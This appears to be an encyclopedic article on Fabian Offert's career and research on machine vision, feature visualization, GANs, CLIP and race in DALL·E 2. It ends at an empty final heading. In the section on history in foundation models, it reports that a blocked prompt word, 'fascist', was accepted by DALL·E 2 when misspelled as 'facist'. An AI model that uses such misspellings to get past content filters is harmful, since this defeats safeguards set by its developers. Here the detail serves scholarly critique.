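# Fabian Offert: career and writings on machine vision and artificial intelligence

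## Career: from the ZKM in Karlsruhe to UC Santa Barbara

Fabian Offert is a digital humanities scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), who studies how machine learning models represent images and culture. Digital humanities research uses computation to study culture, or uses the methods of the humanities to study computation, and Offert does both. His profile at UCSB's Center for Responsible Machine Learning lists his interests as the use of AI in humanities research, especially on images, and the social and technical implications of particular machine learning systems. The second interest places him in critical AI studies, the humanities and social science research on the assumptions, history and politics of AI systems.

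The terms "neural network" and "embedding" recur in his work. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm gradually changes those strengths until the network's outputs fit the examples. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents an image, a word or another object, chosen so that similar objects have vectors that are close together.

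Among humanities scholars who write about AI, Offert is of interest mainly because he examines the workings of specific models and treats what he finds there as philosophy. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, an interview he gave with his UCSB colleague Rita Raley, the two give the example of a network trained to recognise cows in photographs. It may come to rely on the grass behind the animal, and then miss a cow that is standing on sand. Engineers call this shortcut learning. Offert and Raley connect it to the way such models store knowledge. A single unit does many jobs at once, so no part of the network corresponds neatly to the concept "cow". This is both a practical problem and a version of an old question about how a representation differs from the thing it represents. Offert and Raley want to make criticism of AI more exact and therefore harder to dismiss. They are not trying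 to repair the classifier, and it is doubtful that a philosopher's answer would help anyone do so.

### Theatre studies and the ZKM

According to CRML, Offert holds a diploma from the Institute for Applied Theater Studies at Justus Liebig University in Giessen, where he was a fellow of the German National Academic Foundation, a scholarship body for gifted students. CRML also lists curatorial work for German cultural institutions: the ZKM, the Goethe-Institut New York and the Ruhrtriennale, an arts festival in the Ruhr region.

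Offert was an assistant curator at the ZKM, or Center for Art and Media Karlsruhe, a museum with its own research department and laboratories. Both transmediale's *Fabian Offert*, a biography from the Berlin festival of art and digital culture, and UCHRI's *Fabian Offert*, from the University of California Humanities Research Institute, give this title but no years. According to ZKM's *Curatorial Department*, the museum has produced exhibitions since 1989 and has had roughly 15,000 square metres of exhibition space since 1997, with work ranging from oil paintings to apps.

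ZKM's *Sasha Waltz* gives dates for one project, an exhibition that opened on 28 September 2013 and ran into the following winter. It brought the choreographer Sasha Waltz back to her native Karlsruhe for the twentieth anniversary of her dance company, and presented her work in a museum instead of on a stage. Waltz curated it with Peter Weibel. ZKM's credits list Offert as assistant to the project management, and he contributed to the 367-page catalogue, ZKM's *Sasha Waltz* (2014). The assignment suited his theatre degree but had nothing to do with machine learning, and the institutional biographies do not explain how he moved from theatre to machine learning.

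### The doctorate in Santa Barbara

Offert later entered UCSB's graduate program in Media Arts and Technology, where he held a Regents Fellowship, funded by the university. The program is an unusual hybrid of engineering and the arts, and its professors hold joint appointments with art, music, computer science and electrical engineering. George Legrady, its chair at the time, writes in the foreword to *White Noise* (Yan, Crawshaw and Rincon, 2016) that it began in 1999 with a master's degree and added the doctorate in 2005. Students mount an exhibition and publish a catalogue every year. Yan and colleagues credit Juan Manuel Escalante and Fabian Offert as editors of the 2015 volume, *Open Sources*, so Offert was presumably enrolled by then.

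He defended his dissertation on 13 March 2020. UCSB Media Arts and Technology's *News & Events* lists its title as *Critical Machine Vision. Epistemology and Aesthetics of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Machine vision is the analysis or production of images by computer, and convolutional networks were the dominant type of neural network in the field at the time. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image to detect edges and textures, and combines these features, layer by layer, into larger patterns.

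In the abstract, Offert notes that engineers built convolutional networks to process images and then found that the same networks could make them. He treats the results as a new class of technical image and asks what people can learn from such images, and about what. Generative machine learning, he writes, began as a way of visualizing networks whose workings were otherwise opaque. His example is "deep dream", Google's 2015 software for filling photographs with hallucinatory patterns, whose pictures shaped the public's idea of AI. Feature visualization means generating an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, to show what that part responds to. Offert describes deep dream as the same procedure without a specific target.

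Because of this double origin, Offert asks whether a scientist who learns something from an image made with a neural network has learned a fact the network discovered about the world or one it invented. He also asks whether that knowledge was previously in the data, in the model, or only in the scientist who interpreted the image. He concludes that analyzing neural network images matters as much as analyzing explicit bias in AI systems, which had received far more attention.

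He also claims to offer the first comprehensive study of such images, and says that media philosophy and the digital humanities had until then offered almost exclusively general critiques of AI as a speculative technology. Doctoral abstracts tend to play down earlier work in this way, and "almost exclusively" is a strong phrase. But he repeats the underlying complaint, that humanists write about AI in general and seldom about particular systems, in nearly all his later work.

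The defence took place in the Experimental Visualization Lab, which Legrady directed. In an interview in the *White Noise* catalogue, Legrady listed machine vision among the lab's fields and said one of his research questions was why people believe in the machine-generated image when it is a construction. That question is close to Offert's subject, but the overlap does not establish who supervised the thesis.

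### Erlangen, Karlsruhe again, and the UCSB post

Offert already had a research position in Germany before his defence. In early 2020 transmediale introduced him as a doctoral candidate and a researcher in "Synthetic Images as a Means of Knowledge Production", a project paid for by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder. According to CRML, he next held a postdoctoral position at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, within a larger DFG program called "The Digital Image". The two descriptions probably refer to the same work before and after the doctorate.

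At Erlangen he also worked with Peter Bell, his co-author on the first studies of how neural networks process images. *Critical Machine Vision*, a German conference abstract by Bell and Offert (2020), lists both men at Erlangen. It reuses the dissertation's main title and proposes to take apart established computer vision models with the methods of visual studies, so his postdoctoral research directly continued the thesis.

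He also returned to Karlsruhe as an associated researcher in KIM, a group at the University of Arts and Design (HfG) that studied artificial intelligence and media philosophy under Matteo Pasquinelli. Neither CRML nor UCHRI dates the affiliation, but both place it before he joined the UCSB faculty.

UC Santa Barbara appointed Offert assistant professor for the history and theory of the digital humanities between March 2020, when he defended his dissertation, and December 2021, when KIM HfG Karlsruhe (2021) listed him as a professor there. His home department is Germanic and Slavic Studies, and he is affiliated with Comparative Literature and with the Media Arts and Technology program, where he trained. His profile at the university's German department lists courses on artificial intelligence and the digital humanities, as well as courses on German theater and performance art that draw on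 his Giessen degree.

Offert and Raley say they have had students draw artificial intelligence on the first day of class. The drawings used to show robots, but since ChatGPT they look more like neural networks, with the occasional black box. In another exercise, the class reads a notorious 2018 paper that claimed software could infer sexual orientation from a face, and lists its assumptions about both sexuality and AI. Students spot many of the flaws by following the technical text, which in Offert and Raley's experience is hard mostly because of its jargon.

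### AI Forensics

In December 2021, KIM announced that the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had agreed to support "AI Forensics: Accountability through Interpretability in Visual AI Systems". Interpretability research, also called explainable AI, develops technical methods meant to show why a model produces a given output. These methods come from computer science, and scholars in the humanities rarely have the means to apply them. The project set out to change that by building open-source tools and sharing them with universities, public institutions and civil organisations.

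According to Volkswagen Foundation's *AI Forensics*, the entry in the funder's project database, the tools were to work at three levels. Researchers would use them to examine datasets too large for anyone to go through by hand, to reverse-engineer models, and to bring out the social and historical context of finished applications. Alongside the tools, KIM HfG Karlsruhe announced four investigations:

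- the production pipeline of face recognition
- the use of AI in the humanitarian sector
- design methods that take account of bias
- the role of visual AI models in the sciences

The last of these continues the question of the dissertation, and a study of protein folding later came out of the project.

KIM coordinated the consortium. The other partners were Claude Draude at Kassel, Leonardo Impett at Cambridge, Noura Al Moubayed at Durham and Offert at Santa Barbara. AI Forensics also lists an NVIDIA research centre at Durham as technical partner. Offert's biographies call him the project's principal investigator, which probably means that he led the Santa Barbara part, since Pasquinelli's group received and coordinated the grant.

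Before the work began, KIM announced the grant as 1.4 million euros over three years. The Volkswagen Foundation, which funded it, records 1,283,800 euros over three and a half years, from 1 July 2022 to 31 December 2025. The funder's own record is the safer one to cite.

### The Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning

Meanwhile Offert and Raley, a professor of English who works on language models, ran a faculty working group across the University of California with money from UCHRI. They called it Critical Machine Learning Studies because the members wanted to study specific machine learning architectures rather than treat "AI" as one uniform technique. The members came from film and media studies, science and technology studies, German and English. They read technical papers together, including the 2014 paper that introduced the generative adversarial network, in which one network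 makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

In the interview, Offert and Raley defend the narrow focus because models change quickly. Engineers have shown that a model's abilities and behaviour shift when they increase its size or the computation used to train it, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Offert and Raley therefore argue that scholars should study "snapshots", meaning one model at one moment. They concede that talk of AI in general is useful, particularly in policy, where more people can join in. A drawback of their own approach is that a careful study of a snapshot can be out of date by the time it is published.

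UCHRI presents AI Forensics as one of the collaborations that grew from this group. But HUML's *Call for Contributions* refers to the group as a 2023 project, and the Volkswagen Foundation had approved the grant more than a year before that. Either the group started earlier, or the two efforts ran in parallel with some of the same people.

Ideas from the working group went into UCSB's Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning (HUML), which held its first public event on 24 January 2025. Hannes Bajohr, a Germanist at Berkeley who has written a novel with the help of a language model, gave the keynote. HUML reports that a graduate conference followed in March, with papers from Offert's seminar "Critical Theory and/of Artificial Intelligence", and that in May James Smithies presented software for testing language models on archival material.

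The center justifies its existence in HUML's *Call for Contributions* by arguing that developers now train large models on the cultural archive, so "almost all data is now cultural data". Historians and literary scholars know how to ask who recorded something, in what form and for what purpose, and those questions also apply to training data.

Sources differ on Offert's title at the center. UC Santa Barbara's comparative literature program lists him as director, while HUML's staff list gives him and Raley as co-directors. Co-director is more likely correct, because the staff list is the center's own and Offert writes in his German department profile that he co-directs it.

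He and Owen Leonard, a doctoral student in English and former software engineer, organised the conference "Critical AI Studies?" for 9 and 10 October 2026. In HUML's *Call for Contributions* they recall a warning by the literary scholar Alan Liu that interdisciplinary work often takes metaphors from another field but not the knowledge behind them. They suspect the humanities of doing this with AI, and ask whether critical AI studies has its own object of study and methods.

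### Rome, and the current post

In 2025 Offert was Rudolf Wittkower Fellow at the Bibliotheca Hertziana in Rome, the Max Planck Society's institute for art history. The institute's *Asst. Prof. Dr. Fabian Offert* lists his research project there as "Visual Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence" and his book with Impett, *Vector Media*, as forthcoming.

He has since become an associate professor. UCSB Library's *AI in Action*, a notice for a talk on 9 April 2026, still lists him as an assistant professor, while an undated page from UC Santa Barbara's comparative literature program lists him as an associate professor. Neither source gives a date for the promotion. He may have been promoted after April 2026, but university biographies are poor evidence for such dates because departments copy old text. The comparative literature page, for instance, still dates *Vector Media* to 2025, while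 the library gives 2026.

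## Research with Peter Bell on how neural networks see

As a doctoral student, Offert argued in *I know it when I see it* (2017) that a picture meant to explain a neural network is already an interpretation of it. Engineers do much of the interpreting before anyone sees the picture. The title, a phrase a US judge made famous in an obscenity case, refers to the hope that people can understand a network just by seeing inside it. Offert objects that nobody can look inside directly.

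A network represents an image as a point in a space of very many dimensions, where distances tend to lose their meaning, so a programmer first has to reduce the space to two or three dimensions to draw it. The images that most strongly activate a unit usually look like noise, so the programmer also has to steer the procedure that produces them towards images that resemble photographs.

Offert calls the internal states of a network "non-concepts", because they match nothing in the world and people can describe them only in terms of other things. His clearest example comes from word embeddings. To find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", the model computes a point in its embedding space and lists the nearest words, but the point itself may lie between those words and match none of them.

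Offert also discusses Gabriel Goh's experiment on open_nsfw, Yahoo's pornography filter. Goh generated images that the filter rated from most to least pornographic, and the least pornographic showed hills and streams. He inferred that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. Offert comments that pornography has no natural opposite, but that Yahoo built one into the filter and then released it without its training data. He recommends showing many images of an internal state instead of one, but concedes that this is not a general solution. The example also counts somewhat against his scepticism, since the generated images revealed Yahoo's choice.

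### Peter Bell

Peter Bell is an art historian who was working with computer vision well before he encountered Offert's version of these questions. *AI and the Art and Cultural Heritage Image* counts his writing on computer vision as an art-historical tool among the significant theoretical work on the subject, including a 2016 text with Björn Ommer, who later helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion. Bell and Leonardo Impett have also studied the poses of figures in paintings of the Annunciation.

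The research program "The Digital Image" probably brought Bell and Offert together at Erlangen-Nuremberg. Bell has since become a professor at Marburg.

### How feature visualization works

Their main example is feature visualization, which runs a network's training procedure in an unusual way. Training changes the network to suit the images. Feature visualization leaves the network alone and changes the image:

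1. Fill an image with random noise and pass it through the trained network as far as the chosen unit.
2. Measure the unit's activation, meaning how strongly it responds.
3. Work backwards through the network to calculate how a change in each pixel would affect that activation.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat, often thousands of times.

The procedure searches for the image *x* that maximises the unit's activation, *a(x)*. Without constraints, it almost always produces fine-grained static, so engineers add them, a step known as regularization. In effect, they maximise *a(x) − λR(x)*, where *R(x)* penalises unnatural-looking images and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. In practice, they often blur the image between steps or shift it by a few pixels so that only robust patterns remain.

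A natural image prior is a much stronger constraint. The engineer adjusts the input of a second network, which has learned to generate realistic pictures, instead of the pixels themselves. The search can then find only images that this second network can make.

### Perceptual bias and technical metapictures

Offert and Bell's article *Perceptual Bias and Technical Metapictures*, published in *AI & Society* in 2021, describes a bias in machine vision that better training pictures would not remove. Critics usually focus on dataset bias, which comes from the training pictures and which developers try to fix by making them more diverse. Every vision system also has built-in tendencies that determine how it can represent the visual world, and Offert and Bell call the set of these its "perceptual topology". Perceptual bias is the difference between this topology and the way people assume the system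 sees.

Offert and Bell find that neural networks see differently from people in both form and meaning. In form, convolutional networks tend to give texture more weight than shape, so they may classify a picture of an elephant with a cat's fur as "cat". Offert and Bell connect the static in unconstrained visualizations with this preference. In meaning, people expect an object to be coherent in space, but a network spreads its parts across units that each serve many functions, so a picture of what one unit responds to is often a jumble.

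In feature visualizations, blurring makes shapes recognizable and a natural image prior makes whole objects recognizable, but each also removes something peculiar to the network. Offert and Bell conclude that the more legible a feature visualization is, the less it reveals about the network.

Offert and Bell borrow the term "metapicture" from the picture theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who uses it for a picture about pictures. A famous example is Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, in which a painter at work looks out towards the viewer. Mitchell holds that such a picture can sum up a theory of seeing, and Offert and Bell add that it does so only when a viewer interprets it. Feature visualizations seem to offer a theory of how a network sees. Offert and Bell call them "technical" metapictures because part of the interpretation has already taken place in the code. On this view, the visualizations are illustrations,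 and it is a mistake to read them as traces of the network in the way a photograph is a trace of its subject.

Offert and Bell then used the technique to visualize the output units for several categories in InceptionV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is a dataset of web photographs, and its 2012 edition has a thousand categories. The image for "fence" seemed to contain people. Offert and Bell went through the category's 1,300 training photographs and found that a few showed people confined behind fences. The image for "sunglasses" contained landscapes, and the training photographs included many close-ups with scenery reflected in the lenses. Offert and Bell at first took the scenery for desert, an interpretation they had supplied themselves.

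Offert and Bell also ran one of the fence photographs, which prominently shows a person, through Google's reverse image search. It returned the Wikipedia article on chain-link fencing. They suspect that Google's system has some connection with ImageNet, but admit that they cannot verify this.

The case study fits poorly with the claim that legibility and fidelity are inversely proportional. Heavily constrained pictures led Offert and Bell to facts about the training data, which they confirmed by opening the dataset. They measured neither legibility nor fidelity, so the proportion is a figure of speech. The static is also not obviously the more truthful image, since it shows how a network responds to inputs that no camera would produce. The more modest lesson that a feature visualization can suggest a hypothesis seems right, and the imaginary desert is a good reason to check that hypothesis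 against other evidence.

### Generative models for art history

Offert and Bell (2020), in *Generative Digital Humanities*, ask whether images invented by a network could be useful to art historians. They start from a distinction in statistics. To tell apples from oranges, a discriminative model learns only where to draw the line, for instance by colour. It estimates *p(y|x)*, the probability of the label *y* given the image *x*. A generative model learns the whole range of appearances of each fruit, *p(x|y)*, and how common each fruit is, *p(y)*. It then obtains the label by Bayes' rule:

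*p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)*

A generative model takes more work than classification requires, but it can also produce new examples of apples. Offert and Bell argue that generative models suit the humanities better because they stay closer to the material, whereas a discriminative model discards whatever is not useful for classification. They point out that literary scholars already use a generative model in topic modelling, which explains texts as mixtures of recurring groups of words.

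For pictures, they propose the generative adversarial network (GAN). They trained one on 20,000 scenes of the adoration of the Christ Child and another on 50,000 images from the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York. A trained GAN turns any point in its "latent space", the space of its possible inputs, into an image. It can therefore produce pictures that no archive holds, partway between a Marriage at Cana and a Last Supper. They hope historians could move gradually away from a familiar subject and see when it stops being recognisable.

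Offert and Bell then used GANSpace, an algorithm that finds the main directions of variation without labels. One direction in the adoration model changed the number of people in the scene, and one in the MoMA model ran from figurative to abstract. They supplied these descriptions themselves by looking at the results. They say that the experiment only confirmed what they already believed, and that simpler clustering methods would probably have worked as well.

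*Manufacturing Visual Continuity*, a later version of the argument, describes a GAN that Offert and Bell trained on about 1,200 reproductions of four antique statues. In the sequence from the *Boy with Thorn* to the *Laocoön*, the boy's head gradually turns into Laocoön's upper body. They infer that the model had learned the importance of a central human figure, and again concede that one could learn this from the collection itself. They also note that a GAN compresses its material and always loses detail, which weakens the claim that generative models stay close to their material. By the time they added a postscript, models steered by text prompts had largely replaced GANs. Prompts change by whole words or parts of words, which makes it harder to move between images in small steps, although newer tools that steer by edges or poses restore some of that control. The method has yet to produce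 a finding that art historians did not already have.

### The image search engine imgs.ai

The search engine imgs.ai has been of more practical use. Museum catalogues usually let people search only written records, and few of these mention a gesture or a composition. *IMGS.AI* (Offert and Bell, 2024) describes a system that searches the pictures themselves. The system has been in public beta since autumn 2020.

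The software computes an embedding for every image in a collection and works out in advance which embeddings lie closest together. A search mostly involves looking up neighbours and usually takes less than a second. Users can mark results as positive or negative examples. The software then adds or subtracts the corresponding vectors, so the next results contain more or fewer images of that kind.

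What counts as similar depends on the method that produced the embeddings, and the user chooses among four:

- VGG19, an older image classifier, which tends to group works by style
- a pose detector, for works with human figures
- the raw colour values, for works with similar palettes
- CLIP, a model that relates images to text and so allows searches in words

This menu is a sensible response to perceptual bias. Users can switch methods and see how the neighbours change, although the menu does not offer a neutral measure of similarity.

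Offert and Bell are less careful about CLIP. They searched MoMA's collection for "Las Meninas", which hangs in Madrid, and got back photographs by Robert Doisneau and Joel Meyerowitz that play on who is looking at whom. The search also returned Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas*, which they take as a sign that CLIP can recognise a shared composition. But CLIP learned from images together with their captions, and Hamilton's title contains the word "Meninas", so CLIP may have learned the connection from text. The photographs are better evidence, though two well-chosen examples do not show how often such a search works.

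### Generative networks in the sciences

In *Latent Deep Space*, Offert (2021) discusses GAN images in astronomy and medicine, where people may mistake them for observations. Art historians know that the GAN images in their own field are imaginary.

His first case is a 2017 system by Schawinski and colleagues for cleaning up pictures of galaxies. The astronomers artificially degraded clear images and trained a GAN to reverse the damage. It recovered detail beyond the deconvolution limit, the bound on what can be reconstructed from the signal alone. The additional detail comes from the other galaxies in the training set. Schawinski and colleagues reported that the system failed on objects that were rare or absent in that set.

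Offert adds that GANs "fail silently". Noise is visible in a photograph, but a generator returns a plausible galaxy for any input, and nothing in the picture marks the parts it has added. Astronomers who used such pictures to look for unknown properties of galaxies would be searching a space built from known properties.

The consequences are easier to see in medicine. In 2018 Cohen, Luck and Honari trained a GAN to translate between two kinds of MRI scan. When one training set contained too many or too few tumours, the network added tumours to scans or removed them. Offert also examines a 2019 system by Shen and colleagues that reconstructs what people are looking at from their brain activity. The system needed a generator to produce recognisable objects rather than rough silhouettes, but the generator had been trained on ImageNet, which was also the source of the pictures in the experiment.

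Offert overstates his case when he writes that looking at galaxies with a GAN is looking only into the GAN's latent space. The astronomers' network takes the telescope image as its input, and they measured how closely the output matched clear originals, so the result depends on both the telescope and the training set. His stronger point is that a viewer cannot tell what each contributed. He would rather see GANs used openly for speculation, as in Tega Brain's installation *Asunder* (2019), which alters satellite images, for example by removing San Francisco, and runs the results through a climate model.

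### Do networks contain features that people can study?

Offert (2023), in *Can We Read Neural Networks?*, returned to two computer science papers that he regards as the start of a theoretical reflection close to the humanities. In one, from 2014, researchers trained a network to predict the output of short computer programs. In the other, which had already been important to Offert's first paper, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that arbitrary combinations of units yield images as meaningful as those from single units, which suggests that meaning is spread across the whole space of activations. Other humanists were asking similar questions about newer systems. Dobson (2023), in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*, described several strategies for interpreting transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

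In the 2024 German chapter *Maschineninterpretation mit Interpretationsmaschinen*, Offert treats explainable AI as a family of imaging techniques. Offert argues that scholars of images should therefore ask how its pictures come about, what they show and how they show it, as they do with other technical pictures. The chapter starts from the premise that neural networks are opaque, though Offert later objected to calling models black boxes.

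It also takes on the opposing view directly. In 2020 a group around Chris Olah and Gabriel Goh at OpenAI compared feature visualization to the early microscope, and asked what people would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Offert replies with the paradox of legibility. (He also describes Anthropic, which grew out of this circle, as a company devoted to interpreting image systems; it is the developer of the Claude language models.)

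Olah's side has good answers. The same constraints apply to every unit in a network, so if one unit yields curves and its neighbour yields something else, the difference must come from the network. Offert himself reproduces the group's comparison of four differently built networks, all of which have units that seem to specialise in curves. Tracing connections between units also does not depend on pictures. The finding that meaning is spread over many units counts against reading single neurons, but not against features, because a feature may be a direction in the whole space. Offert and Bell's experiment with adoration scenes found such directions.

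*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested whether people could use the generated pictures to predict how strongly a unit would respond to photographs. The pictures helped, so they carry some information about the network, but ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit helped more. Participants found some visualizations intuitive, while others matched no concept they could name. These results support Offert's caution about legible pictures but weaken the stronger claim that a picture can't be both legible and evidence about the network.

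There is still demand for pictures that people grasp at once. *SketchXplain* (2026) explains the decisions of image classifiers through sketches meant to be simple, quick to understand and coherent with the user's beliefs, evidence and hypotheses. It explains individual decisions, so it does not settle whether networks contain features. But Offert's 2017 warning applies to it, because an explanation chosen to agree with what viewers already believe could easily leave out the people behind the fence.

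## Studies of large models, 2022 to 2024

From 2022 Offert wrote mainly about foundation models, large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Three of his four main papers from these years depend on CLIP, the OpenAI model that imgs.ai uses for searches by word.

### How CLIP matches pictures with words

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted the networks to make the vectors of true pairs more alike and those of all other combinations less alike.

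The measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

Here *a · b* is the dot product, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and *|a|* is the length of *a*. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that CLIP first rescales every vector to length 1, so the dot product alone gives the score.

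CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a photograph of a tomato has the vector (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5, and there are three possible captions:

| Caption | Vector | Dot product | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a tomato" | (8, 6, 0) | 48 | 5 × 10 | 0.96 |
| "a photo of a fire engine" | (2, 0, 0) | 6 | 5 × 2 | 0.60 |
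| "a photo of a snowy field" | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 5 × 4 | 0.00 |

The tomato caption scores highest. To turn scores into probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a constant and applies the softmax function, which makes them add up to one. With a constant of 10, the tomato caption gets about 97%, the fire engine caption 3% and the third caption almost nothing. Without the tomato caption, the fire engine caption would get more than 99%, because the procedure cannot indicate that none of the captions fits.

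The method works well for many purposes. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million training examples, but CLIP was poor at counting objects. Radford and colleagues also found that putting "A photo of a" before the label raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that a single-word label could be ambiguous, since "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete.

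OpenAI built its image generator DALL·E 2 on CLIP. According to *A Friendly Face* (2023), one part of the generator converts the user's prompt into a CLIP image vector, and another part makes a picture from that vector. CLIP's associations with a phrase therefore influence the pictures DALL·E 2 produces.

### Pictures of the past

In *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, Offert (2023) asks how foundation models depict the past. The title refers to an essay by Walter Benjamin, from whom Offert takes the idea that technology shapes how people see history. People already know the past through photographs, films and paintings, so he asks what a model adds. He uses a model's "concept of history" to mean any consistent pattern in its responses to prompts about the past, without attributing a mind to the model.

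Since OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, Offert studied the model indirectly. He first used imgs.ai to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art for "images of the Holocaust". Some results were connected to the Holocaust, including photographs by the US Army Signal Corps. The search also returned unrelated images: several pairs of shoes, volcanic lava, a collage of stamps, and a scene from a film set in Spain. Offert argues that all of these could belong to the visual language of Holocaust memory, and that CLIP has learned that this language works through metaphor. Every result was black and white, perhaps partly because art museums own a great deal of black-and-white photography.

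Offert then tested image generators. DALL·E 2 rejected the prompt "a color photo of a fascist parade, 1935" because OpenAI had blocked the word "fascist", but it accepted the misspelling "facist". In October 2022 it produced a mass rally in a vaguely western European city, with bright red flags against subdued browns. These are the colours of early Kodachrome slide film, familiar from Hugo Jäger's photographs of Nazi Germany, though the prompt had not mentioned Kodachrome. With both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, Offert found it very hard to get a colour picture of such a parade that did not look like old film or a colourized print. The models could generate an astronaut riding a horse on the moon, but they could hardly depict a decade without imitating its photographic technique.

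Prompts for particular works and events failed in another way. DALL·E 2 returned an image of a serene Black family for "Laocoön and His Sons, between 27 BC and 68 AD", a marble group that shows a Trojan priest and his sons being killed by snakes. The prompt "Tank Man, 1989", which refers to the man who blocked a column of tanks after the Tiananmen protests, produced an image of a soldier looking proudly at a tank. Offert calls foundation models "contingency machines" because they have to return something for every prompt, however wrong.

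In what he calls a polemical summary, Offert says that for these models the recent past is black and white and the distant past is made of marble. The claim about marble has little support, because his only prompt about antiquity names a marble sculpture, and the resulting image showed a family. He also concludes that fascism can never return in the visual world of these models, since the company censors the word and the models show fascism only as old film. A few pictures are thin evidence for such a broad claim, and a user of Stable Diffusion, which didn't block the word, could leave the date out of the prompt.

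The claim about style has held up better. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested it on 30,000 images from three open models, using prompts that combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods and a classifier that labelled each image's style. For the 1930s, between 73% and 79% of each model's images were monochrome, although no prompt asked for this. Seventeenth-century scenes were mostly paintings or engravings. When they told one model to be photorealistic and avoid monochrome, its 1930s scenes changed, but about half became paintings. The classifier had no category for sculpture, so it could not have identified any images as marble sculpture.

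Their results also complicate the idea of a past sealed off from the present, because some images of the past contain modern objects, such as a laptop. An automated check, which agreed with human judges three times out of four, flagged anachronisms in a quarter of one model's 1930s images.

### Race and the hidden words in DALL·E 2

The family in the Laocoön picture was Black because of a change OpenAI had made three months earlier. On 18 July 2022 the company announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied to prompts that specify neither race nor gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's evaluation, users were twelve times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

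The same day, Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". It returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Africa". Baio inferred that OpenAI was secretly adding such words to the end of some prompts, and that the model had put them on the signs because the sentence was unfinished. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the practice to New Scientist in *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022), and said that the system chose race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

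*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan 2022) uses this episode as its main evidence. Offert wrote it with Thao Phan, who studies race and gender in algorithmic culture and was then at Monash University in Melbourne. They ask what happens to a human concept like race when a model turns pictures into vectors, and observe that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. A longer journal version, *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan 2024), adds their own tests. In one from October 2023, DALL·E 2 still produced a picture of a lawyer holding a sign with a garbled "East Asia".

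Offert and Phan's central idea is "semantic compression". Ordinary compression saves space by exploiting repetition, such as the large amount of red in a picture of a tomato. CLIP reduces the picture to 512 numbers that have meaning only through their distance from the vectors of other pictures and texts. This makes all pictures comparable, a point that Impett and Offert later developed into "neural exchange value". Offert and Phan argue that the process dissolves human concepts and replaces them with "machinic" ones, which work differently but are neither simpler nor worse. Whiteness survives the process as the default for a person whom the prompt does not describe, and OpenAI could interrupt this default only with hidden keywords.

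They therefore object to the word "bias", which suggests a statistical error. In their view DALL·E 2 reproduced, with "devastating accuracy" as the preprint puts it, the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture. They also think critics spend too much effort on datasets. The datasets are now so large that people need a model to search them, and one well-known critique of the LAION collection of web images relied on a search tool that itself ran on CLIP. Worse, a critic who lists the missing pictures helps the company present its next model as complete. (They write that LAION was the training data for CLIP, but OpenAI's original model used a dataset of its own.)

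Other measurements support the claim that whiteness is a default. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that when DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion each generated 50 images for the prompt "person", at least 70% of the people in each set were white. The models' agreement on race is more striking because they differed on gender, with DALL·E 2 leaning towards men and Stable Diffusion towards women.

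Offert and Phan did not measure anything in the feature space, the vector space where race is supposed to disappear and return. Their evidence consists of prompts and finished pictures, and a default in the pictures could come from CLIP, the image generator, or the training data. The accuracy claim is also hard to check while the training data remain secret. The episode does show that OpenAI changed the prompts without changing the model's associations.

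OpenAI later made prompt rewriting an open feature. In October 2023 it put DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023), which expanded the user's request before passing it on. When Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding a sign, the visible prompt described a "young East Asian male lawyer". Early in 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Many people called this an overcorrection, but Offert and Phan call it an undercorrection because it erases the historical injustice that made the correction necessary.

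Image generators have since changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation as part of the language model itself, with reliable lettering in place of DALL·E 2's garbled signs. Since April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the system can also reason about a basic prompt and search the web before generating an image. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro does the same. A generator that can look up "Tank Man" is less likely to invent him, so some of the failures Offert described in 2022 are probably obsolete. The question of who completes an incomplete prompt, and with what, now applies to nearly every generated picture. Researchers are still working on how to measure the outcome, as in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring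 Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

### CLIP as a tool for art historians

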